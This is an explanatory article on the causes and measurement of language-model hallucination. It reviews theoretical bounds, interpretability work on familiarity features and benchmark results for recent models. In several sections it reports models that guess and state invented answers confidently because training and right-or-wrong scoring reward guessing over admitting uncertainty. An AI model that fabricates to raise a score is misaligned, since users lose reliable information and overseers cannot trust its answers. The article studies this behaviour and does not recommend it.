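The singleton rate measures only the risk that the next question drawn from the same source as the training data concerns something new. It leaves out private facts and events after the training cutoff, because that source doesn't contain them. A developer could train on some private records with permission, but a public product cannot hold the records of everyone who might use it. Retraining can add recent events, but the model will still lack those that happen after the new cutoff.

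Developers cannot collect correct answers about things that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names would make it true. A writer could stop and admit to not knowing, but people rarely write like that, so a base model is unlikely to do it. Developers also cannot list every made-up name, because users can always invent another. The model would need some general way to recognise that it does not know a name.

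### Why fabrication is not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and a finished product need not be calibrated in their sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that has a calculator and a stored list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the list is correct, the program never fabricates. Because the program would imitate ordinary text very poorly, its δ is large and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

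Suppose two models each receive 1,000 birthday questions, 200 of them about people missing from the training data, and both answer the other 800 correctly. The first guesses on the 200 and gets about one right by luck, while the second declines to answer them. Both have an accuracy of about 80%, but the first gives about 199 false answers and the second gives none. Their net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, are about +60 and +80. The missing data limits the accuracy of both models, but only the first fabricates. The second must be able to tell which birthdays it knows, and the statistical argument does not cover how it could do that.

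Later training does move models away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with their theory, but it is weak evidence that the later training reduced fabrication, because a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident. They argue that later training often encourages guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

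Avoiding errors can also make a model less useful. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies a trade-off between hallucination and variety. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of formal languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones. The question-and-answer program is an extreme case, since it makes no mistakes but cannot write anything new.

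### Claims that no model can avoid errors

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct output, where the correct outputs can follow any rule a computer could calculate.

The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. One list contains every model at every stage of its training, and another contains every possible question. The proof defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also has to differ from the answers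 of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers specifically to defeat the models, so it does not show that models must fail on birthdays, refund rules or anything else users ask about. Xu and colleagues also give some more natural examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are more than a million such strings of length 20, and the number doubles with each extra character, so a model with limited computing time must eventually fail. Adding more facts to the training data would not remove this computational limit.

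*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds the question of whether a computer program will ever stop running. In 1936 Turing proved that no method can answer this for every program. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could store the corrections and would have the method Turing ruled out. Users do ask whether a piece of code will finish, so this example is closer to real use. But many ordinary programs are easy to judge, and an assistant can say that it cannot tell.

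Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge. They acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities, although developers mostly need to know how often a model will be wrong.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. Suppose a process produces the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but together they come up only about once in a million draws. Similarly, a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and almost never make a mistake in use.

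With enough correct training data, the probability of an error can provably fall below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. Most questions are below some length, and only finitely many strings of characters are that short, so with enough examples drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, the program will have seen nearly all the questions that come up.

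The amount of data this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the length of the question. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters, and "When was Einstein born" has 22. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount can be huge but say that practical assumptions about language could reduce it. A real model needs far fewer examples than Rote Memorizer because it can recognise that two differently worded questions mean the same thing, but it still cannot infer an arbitrary answer from a question's wording.

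Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, since it shows that infinitely many errors need not matter in practice. It does not refute Kalai and Vempala's singleton bound, which assumes that the training data and the real world follow the same distribution. Suzuki and colleagues set that bound aside as a result about training data that differs from the real world. The two results are compatible because the chance of meeting an unseen question can approach zero as the data grows without limit and still be 20% for the training set a developer has.

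## Why does a model answer an unfamiliar question instead of declining?

A model that lacks a fact could say that it doesn't know, but training often makes it default to giving the kind of answer the question calls for. Models have internal signals that mark a name as unfamiliar, but these don't always lead them to decline. Most tests also give no credit for declining, so developers who train for high scores have little reason to discourage guessing.

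Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, can either guess or decline when it doesn't know an answer. When researchers at Anthropic gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but text that begins this way usually continues with the name of a sport. When they asked it the question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The model had learned to guess during pretraining and to decline in a chat during fine-tuning.

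### Falling back on a typical answer

Simpler neural networks also have a default prediction for unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them images, and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits, then gave it pictures of a 6 rotated further and further. The probability it gave each digit moved towards that digit's share of the training data, about 10%.

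That is the best prediction for a network that cannot see the picture at all. The team calls it the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction c that minimises

(1/N) × Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right output for example i, and L is the training penalty.

Each layer of such a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. By the end, the biases largely determine the output, and the team found that the biases alone produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. There are exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

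A model can also default to refusing. In one set of experiments, networks learned to predict the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that cannot use its input does better by abstaining. Networks trained this way became more cautious on unusual inputs.

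### What unfamiliar training examples teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a language model's replies to unfamiliar questions mirror the replies in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. An example is unfamiliar if it requires facts the model did not learn in pretraining.

Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar birthdays would teach it to guess, and the training penalty shows why. At first the model can't connect the names with the dates, but it can learn that the reply is always a date. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty per example is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, the penalty is ln 36,500, or about 10.5. Training lowers the penalty, so it pushes the model towards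 guessing a date.

To test their proposal, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions with four options. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how little probability the pretrained model gave to the right answer. They made two training sets, both with the right answers to familiar questions spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The right answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but in the second set, half were B and half were C.

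On familiar test questions, both versions of the model gave the right letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards giving each letter 25%, while the second moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was. The training penalty explains the difference. On the unfamiliar examples in the second set, an even guess over four letters receives a penalty of ln 4, or 1.39, per question, while an even guess over B and C receives only ln 2, or 0.69.

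The team next used TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They trained one version of the model on the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. They trained a second version with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it replied "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar.

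The team trained a third version on just as many "I don't know" replies but attached them to questions at random. Its refusal rate did not depend on how familiar the test question was. The second version's behaviour therefore came from pairing refusals with questions the model could not answer, not from the number of refusals. This explanation fits the later experiment by Becker's team, in which unknown claims in the other training replies made a model refuse less often.

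Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two further versions, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in the first version and scored 0 in the second. A blind guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

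Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to grade replies during this training, and it may also lack the facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models on examples in which every unfamiliar statement was correct, and the models learned to give high grades to unfamiliar statements in general. Training with such a reward model could lead a chatbot to invent things. In biographies written by Llama 2 7B, 47% of the claims were true after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, and 64% after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to give low grades to unfamiliar claims. For book and film plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

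These experiments are strong evidence of causation, because the team changed the replies or rewards and kept the other training details the same. But each model learned only one kind of task, and a general assistant would need many defaults, such as a date for a birthday and a title for a book. Dang and colleagues found that new facts most harm a model's answers to questions of the same kind. This suggests that a model can learn separate defaults, but Kang's team did not test it. Their explanation also covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, and users often ask about things that a model partly knows.

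### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model can have a separate default response to unfamiliar questions only if something inside it distinguishes them from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

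The team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks a model's internal state into a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal representation space. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They also subtracted the known share from the unknown share, and looked for features that separated known from unknown names well for all four kinds of name.

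One known-name feature was active for both "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. An unknown-name feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. In a further test on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features less active.

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, the team changed the model's internal state x while it processed a question:

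new x = x + αd

Here d is the direction of the feature and α sets the strength of the push. The features came from the base model, but the push was applied to the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. In one case, the model had declined a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the push.

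The team also altered the model's weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests the chat model normally uses this direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts about a name. They attend less to an unknown name than to a known one, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less even to a known name. Dang's team saw a similar loss of attention to names after training on new facts.

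A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. In the chat models, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature whose activity just before an answer helped to predict whether that answer would be wrong. The feature was also active in text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it would correctly identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model therefore has some information about whether it will make an error, but not enough to decline exactly the questions it would get wrong.

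### A default to decline, and how it fails

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. They built a simplified map of which features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces a particular token. When a question is in chat form, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features that respond to well-known names and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer.

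When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features connected with Jordan activate the "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Michael Batkin's name does not activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes used words that suggested uncertainty.

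The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model did not have a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined. This is good evidence that familiarity with the name contributed to the false answer. Something similar might explain why GPT-4o recognised an obscure hacking contest but invented its challenges, though nobody has examined the model's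 internals in that case.

The map is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get notable effects. They examined only a few questions in detail, so their results do not show how many of the model's fabrications arise this way.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name without declining

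Newer experiments show that a model can have a clear internal signal that something is unfamiliar and still answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes, and even the version with 11 billion weights almost never refused. Google's Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, though its familiarity signal was weaker.

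A familiarity signal alone does not make a model decline. Fine-tuning may have to teach the model to decline in response to that signal. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals, and the features they found in the base model could control refusals in the chat model. The Bielik models may have lacked such a connection between the signal and refusal, but this is a guess.

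*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 4 12B's internal signal of how familiar a name is was connected to whether it declined a question, but did not fully determine it. The model declined questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those its internal state marked as less familiar. Pushing that state towards "unfamiliar" for well-known names led to more refusals. But among unknown and invented athletes, the strength of the signal did not predict which questions the model would decline.

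A second direction, in later layers, controlled refusals more directly. Steering the model along this direction suppressed refusals without changing the familiarity signal. The model could therefore represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer, so improving the familiarity signal alone may not increase refusals.

There is also some doubt about how much pushing a feature can reveal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeats the earlier experiment with the unknown-name feature on 400 questions about unknown names. The number of questions the model declined rose from 132 to 316. It switched from answering to declining on 197 questions, and from declining to answering on 13.

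This confirms that the push works, but the push was very strong. Ferrando's team had chosen strengths about twice the size of the model's internal state, and the later experiment used the low end of their range. A push that strong shows what the feature can cause, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use. The experiment in which Ferrando's team removed the direction from the weights is better evidence of that, though removing it could also have disturbed other processes.

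### When a guess raises the score

A developer decides whether a model should answer or decline when it is unsure, and test scores may influence that choice. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability q scores q on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing raises its average score whenever it has any chance of being right. If it guesses people's birthdays, for example, it gains a point for each correct guess and loses none for the many false ones.

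The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, changes this. If "I don't know" still scores 0, the average score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 on average by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would score above zero on average whenever q was above two-thirds.

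The table gives the average score for answering at different thresholds.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in a test's instructions. Otherwise, a model that often declines would do better on tests with heavy penalties for wrong answers, and one that rarely declines would do better on tests with light penalties. A model given the threshold could adjust and do well on both. Older versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams also deducted points for wrong answers.

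"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two public leaderboards, to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in any meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. The team surveyed only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence, so the nine-in-ten result can't be generalized to all tests. AA-Omniscience, for example, deducts a point for each wrong answer.

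SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models show how much accuracy alone can leave out. Kalai and colleagues give these percentages in OpenAI's summary of their paper. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

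On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the newer model scores far higher, but both would have done better by declining every question, because even the newer model was right on fewer than half of the questions it answered. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

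### Is scoring the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues make a convincing case that right-or-wrong marking favours guessing, but a test's marking scheme does not itself change a model's weights. It can influence the model if a developer uses similar rewards in training or releases the version with the best score. In the same summary, they acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They support their argument with a proof and a survey, but the paper's main text includes no experiment that trains models under different marking schemes.

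Kang and colleagues provide the best experimental support. Their Llama 2 models guessed or abstained depending on the reward for abstaining during training. The experiment shows that training a model on a marking scheme can make it guess, but not how much public benchmarks influence the rewards that companies use. OpenAI released the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower, so at least one company did not choose its models by that score alone.

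Models also start fabricating before anyone scores them this way. A base model guesses because it imitates text, and the singleton bound applies to it however it is later tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can then teach a model to guess, as in Kang's first TriviaQA version. Scoring therefore better explains why developers might leave the guessing in place than where it comes from.

Later training also discourages refusals in other ways. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that do not exist, reports from earlier studies that models trained to be helpful decline less often, even when a question has no answer. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining. Right-or-wrong rewards could cause this second effect, since developers often train reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. The effect of helpfulness training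 is harder to attribute to benchmarks, because it may just reflect graders' preference for replies that contain an answer.

A better marking scheme would also require a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. To follow the rule at t = 0.75, it must distinguish a question it has an 80% chance of getting right from one where the chance is 70%. The error-predicting feature in Gemma separated right from wrong answers only moderately well. Heavier penalties could make a model with poor estimates decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

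### How the causes fit together

Pretraining enables a model to produce a plausible answer to almost any question. Fine-tuning determines how the model responds to questions that seem unfamiliar, and familiarity signals influence which questions it treats as unfamiliar. Test scores can affect the result indirectly by influencing which examples and rewards developers choose.

Two similar fabrications can therefore need different remedies. If a model invents a biography for an athlete it has registered as unknown, its training has not connected that signal to a refusal. If it credits Karpathy with someone else's paper, the connection may work, but the signal depends on the name rather than the requested fact. Relabelling unfamiliar training examples addresses the first problem more directly than the second. The second would also require training examples about familiar people, covering less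 familiar details that the model has not learned.

Most of this remains unproven for the largest commercial models. Kang's experiments on learned defaults used one model with 7 billion weights, and Ferrando's on familiarity features used models with up to 9 billion. The newer studies of familiarity used models with up to 12 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model, and the researchers traced only a few of its answers. Larger models may have similar mechanisms, since the familiarity signals appear in several model families, but the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model.

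The scoring explanation is the least tested on commercial models, because outsiders rarely know which rewards a company used. A company could test it by training two copies of a large model on the same data and changing only the reward for declining, as Kang's team did with Llama 2. If the copies differed little on unfamiliar questions, the reward for declining could not be a major cause of their guessing.

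## How often do current models fabricate when they lack the answer?

When they lack an answer, some current models usually make one up, while others rarely do. On a test of hard factual questions in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave false answers to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so for 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 also gave more correct answers than any other model, so knowing more does not by itself stop a model from making things up.

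### What AA-Omniscience asks

These figures come from AA-Omniscience, whose questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Jackson and colleagues produced the original 6,000 questions by having GPT-5 extract facts from authoritative sources, then revise or discard any question that was ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. For instance, a revision to a question about a contract law case added that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020.

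The team also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Only an expert in the field is expected to know the answers, so a typical user would probably see far fewer errors than these scores suggest. The selection may also make models from 2025 look a little worse than later ones, because the team chose questions partly based on what the earlier models got wrong. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so the test covers mostly obscure facts and few recent events.

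The models answer from memory. They are told to give only the answer, and that saying they don't know or need more context or tools is better than answering wrongly. The grading is lenient when a model expresses doubt. For example, if a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the reply counts as declined, even though one of the two is right. Most answers marked wrong are therefore stated without doubt, which is close to what fabrication means here, although some may repeat an error from the training data.

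### From GPT-5 to Gemini 4

At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) were the most accurate of 36 models, each answering 39% of questions correctly. Of the questions it did not get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%, a share called the hallucination rate. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0.

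By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy, the highest on the test so far, with a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. As the newsletter writer karozieminski points out, it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Jackson and colleagues gave it a net score of 20, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 37 of every 100 questions wrongly. It failed to answer 43 correctly, and 37/43 is 86%.

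The table gives percentages except in the last column. A tilde marks a figure calculated from rounded published figures. Such a figure may be off by a point, or by a few points if it is a hallucination rate.

| Model | Date and version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, v1 | 39 | 81 | ~49 | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025, v1 | 36 | ~49 | ~31 | 5 |
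| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025, v1 | 16 | 26 | ~22 | ~−6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026, v1 | 57 | 86 | ~37 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026, v1 | 67 | ~73 | ~24 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 68 | ~69 | ~22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026, v1.1 | ~59 | 11 | ~5 | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it more often said it didn't know, but it also gave far fewer right answers. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's and about 56% of GPT-5's were wrong, so a user had no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

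Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), is better in both respects. It declines often, and only about 7% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy cannot be much above 48%, about 20 points below Claude Fable 5.1's.

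### Why the new version is not like for like

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that no longer challenged the models, along with 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty or ambiguous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the replies in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

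Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Because the change affected models differently, small differences between scores from different versions are meaningless. The gap between GPT-5.5's 86% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is probably too large to come from the new questions alone, but comparisons within one version are safer.

Developers could train on the questions the company publishes for version 1.1, but there is little sign of this so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991.

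Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. This gives developers who want to rank well some reason to discourage guessing. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed did not give them one.

### Why the lowest rate can belong to a weak model

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. A model can have a rate of 1% even if it answers almost no questions correctly. If it answers 3 of every 100 questions correctly and 1 wrongly, and declines the other 96, it hallucinates on 1 of the 97 questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 1%. Its net score is +2. Jackson and colleagues report that the best net score in September was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

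Those counts are invented, but a model this small probably does answer few of the questions correctly. Among the open models tested at launch, accuracy rose clearly with size. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may still suit products that can pass difficult questions to a search tool. On its own, such a model would be poorly suited to giving legal or medical advice.

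Size predicted the hallucination rate much less well. Larger open models did not consistently fabricate less, and Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small NVIDIA model, had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. General ability was not a reliable predictor either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad set of other tests but had high hallucination rates, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on this test than expected from its general scores.

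The best model at launch also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and engineering. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science and engineering. A developer building a product for one subject should therefore compare models on that subject rather than rely on the overall score. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to other languages.

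### A developer's own measurements

Anthropic also tests its models for factual errors without web search and reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's behaviour in pre-release tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The model answered 60.1% correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

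By the AA-Omniscience definition, Claude Mythos Preview's hallucination rate would be 27.0/39.9, or about 68%. This is close to the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 in version 1.1, although the models and questions are different. Claude Mythos Preview answered far more questions correctly than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (41%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.2%), yet it gave wrong answers about twice as often as it said it was unsure. Outsiders cannot check this result because the questions are internal to the company.

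### Asking about things that do not exist

A wrong answer on these tests may come from a fact that the model learned only partly. *PhantomBench*, released in June 2026, avoids this problem with questions about 62,411 terms and names that its creators believe do not exist. They made the terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made the names, such as the invented conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", by combining parts of real ones. They then discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

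The team asked 21 models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They used the full set for six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, and smaller samples for the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained. Pointing out a problem with the question or expressing enough doubt also counted as abstaining, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels matched those of four human raters at least as well as any one rater's labels matched the others'.

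This rule is probably too strict in some cases. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so it is sensible to explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. Under the rule, that explanation counts as a hallucination unless the model adds a caveat. The rates for questions about meaning may therefore be too high, especially for terms made of ordinary medical words. Some of the terms may also exist without appearing in Dolma, which contains no text after 2023.

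The rule can also miss fabrications, because a model can say that it doesn't recognise a disease and then invent facts about a similar one. When the team read 64 replies counted as abstentions, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false.

### When the question assumes the thing exists

The six open models wrongly said an invented thing existed 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it did, but gave an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The table shows the percentage of replies counted as hallucinations for five models on the smaller samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

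| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 48 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4 | 55 | 5 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 29 | 29 |

The contrast is clearest in GPT-OSS 20B, which almost always doubted an invented term when asked directly whether it existed, but explained more than half of the terms when the question was worded as if they were real. Similarly, in the familiarity experiments with Bielik and Gemma 4, models could detect that a name was unfamiliar and still answer. A customer who half remembers a product name is more likely to ask what the product does than whether it exists, so the lower fabrication rate on direct questions is a poor guide to ordinary use.

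The question's assumption that something exists is only one cause of fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B explained the meaning of 26% of the invented terms but gave a date for fewer than 1%, although both kinds of question assume that the term exists. The team suggests that models fabricate more when many different answers would sound plausible. A loose explanation is easier to assemble from a term's parts than a year is, and it may not be false, as "levamisole dermatitis" shows. For names, Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better when asked directly whether something existed, so developers cannot rely on that question as a check.

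### Size, reasoning and specialised training

Larger models were not consistently better at declining to answer. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the hallucination rate on invented names in the Qwen 3 family fell from 27% with 1.7 billion weights to 10% with 14 billion, but was 27% again with 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 5% with 8 billion weights to 21% with 70 billion. The team does not explain these rises. A large model may have more related material to build an answer from, but differences in fine-tuning could also be responsible.

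In *PhantomBench*, models built to reason before answering mostly fabricated more than the others, except when asked directly whether something exists. This fits the earlier finding about reasoning training from AbstentionBench, a broader test. But *PhantomBench* does not compare two versions of one model that differ only in this training, so its results are weak evidence that the training causes the difference.

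Longer reasoning did not appear to increase fabrication. When GPT-OSS 20B moved from low to medium effort, its average fabrication rate fell from 47% to 29% on terms and from 51% to 42% on names. These figures include only replies that reached a final answer. At medium effort, the model tended to run out of space before finishing, and it may have left unanswered the questions on which it would have fabricated.

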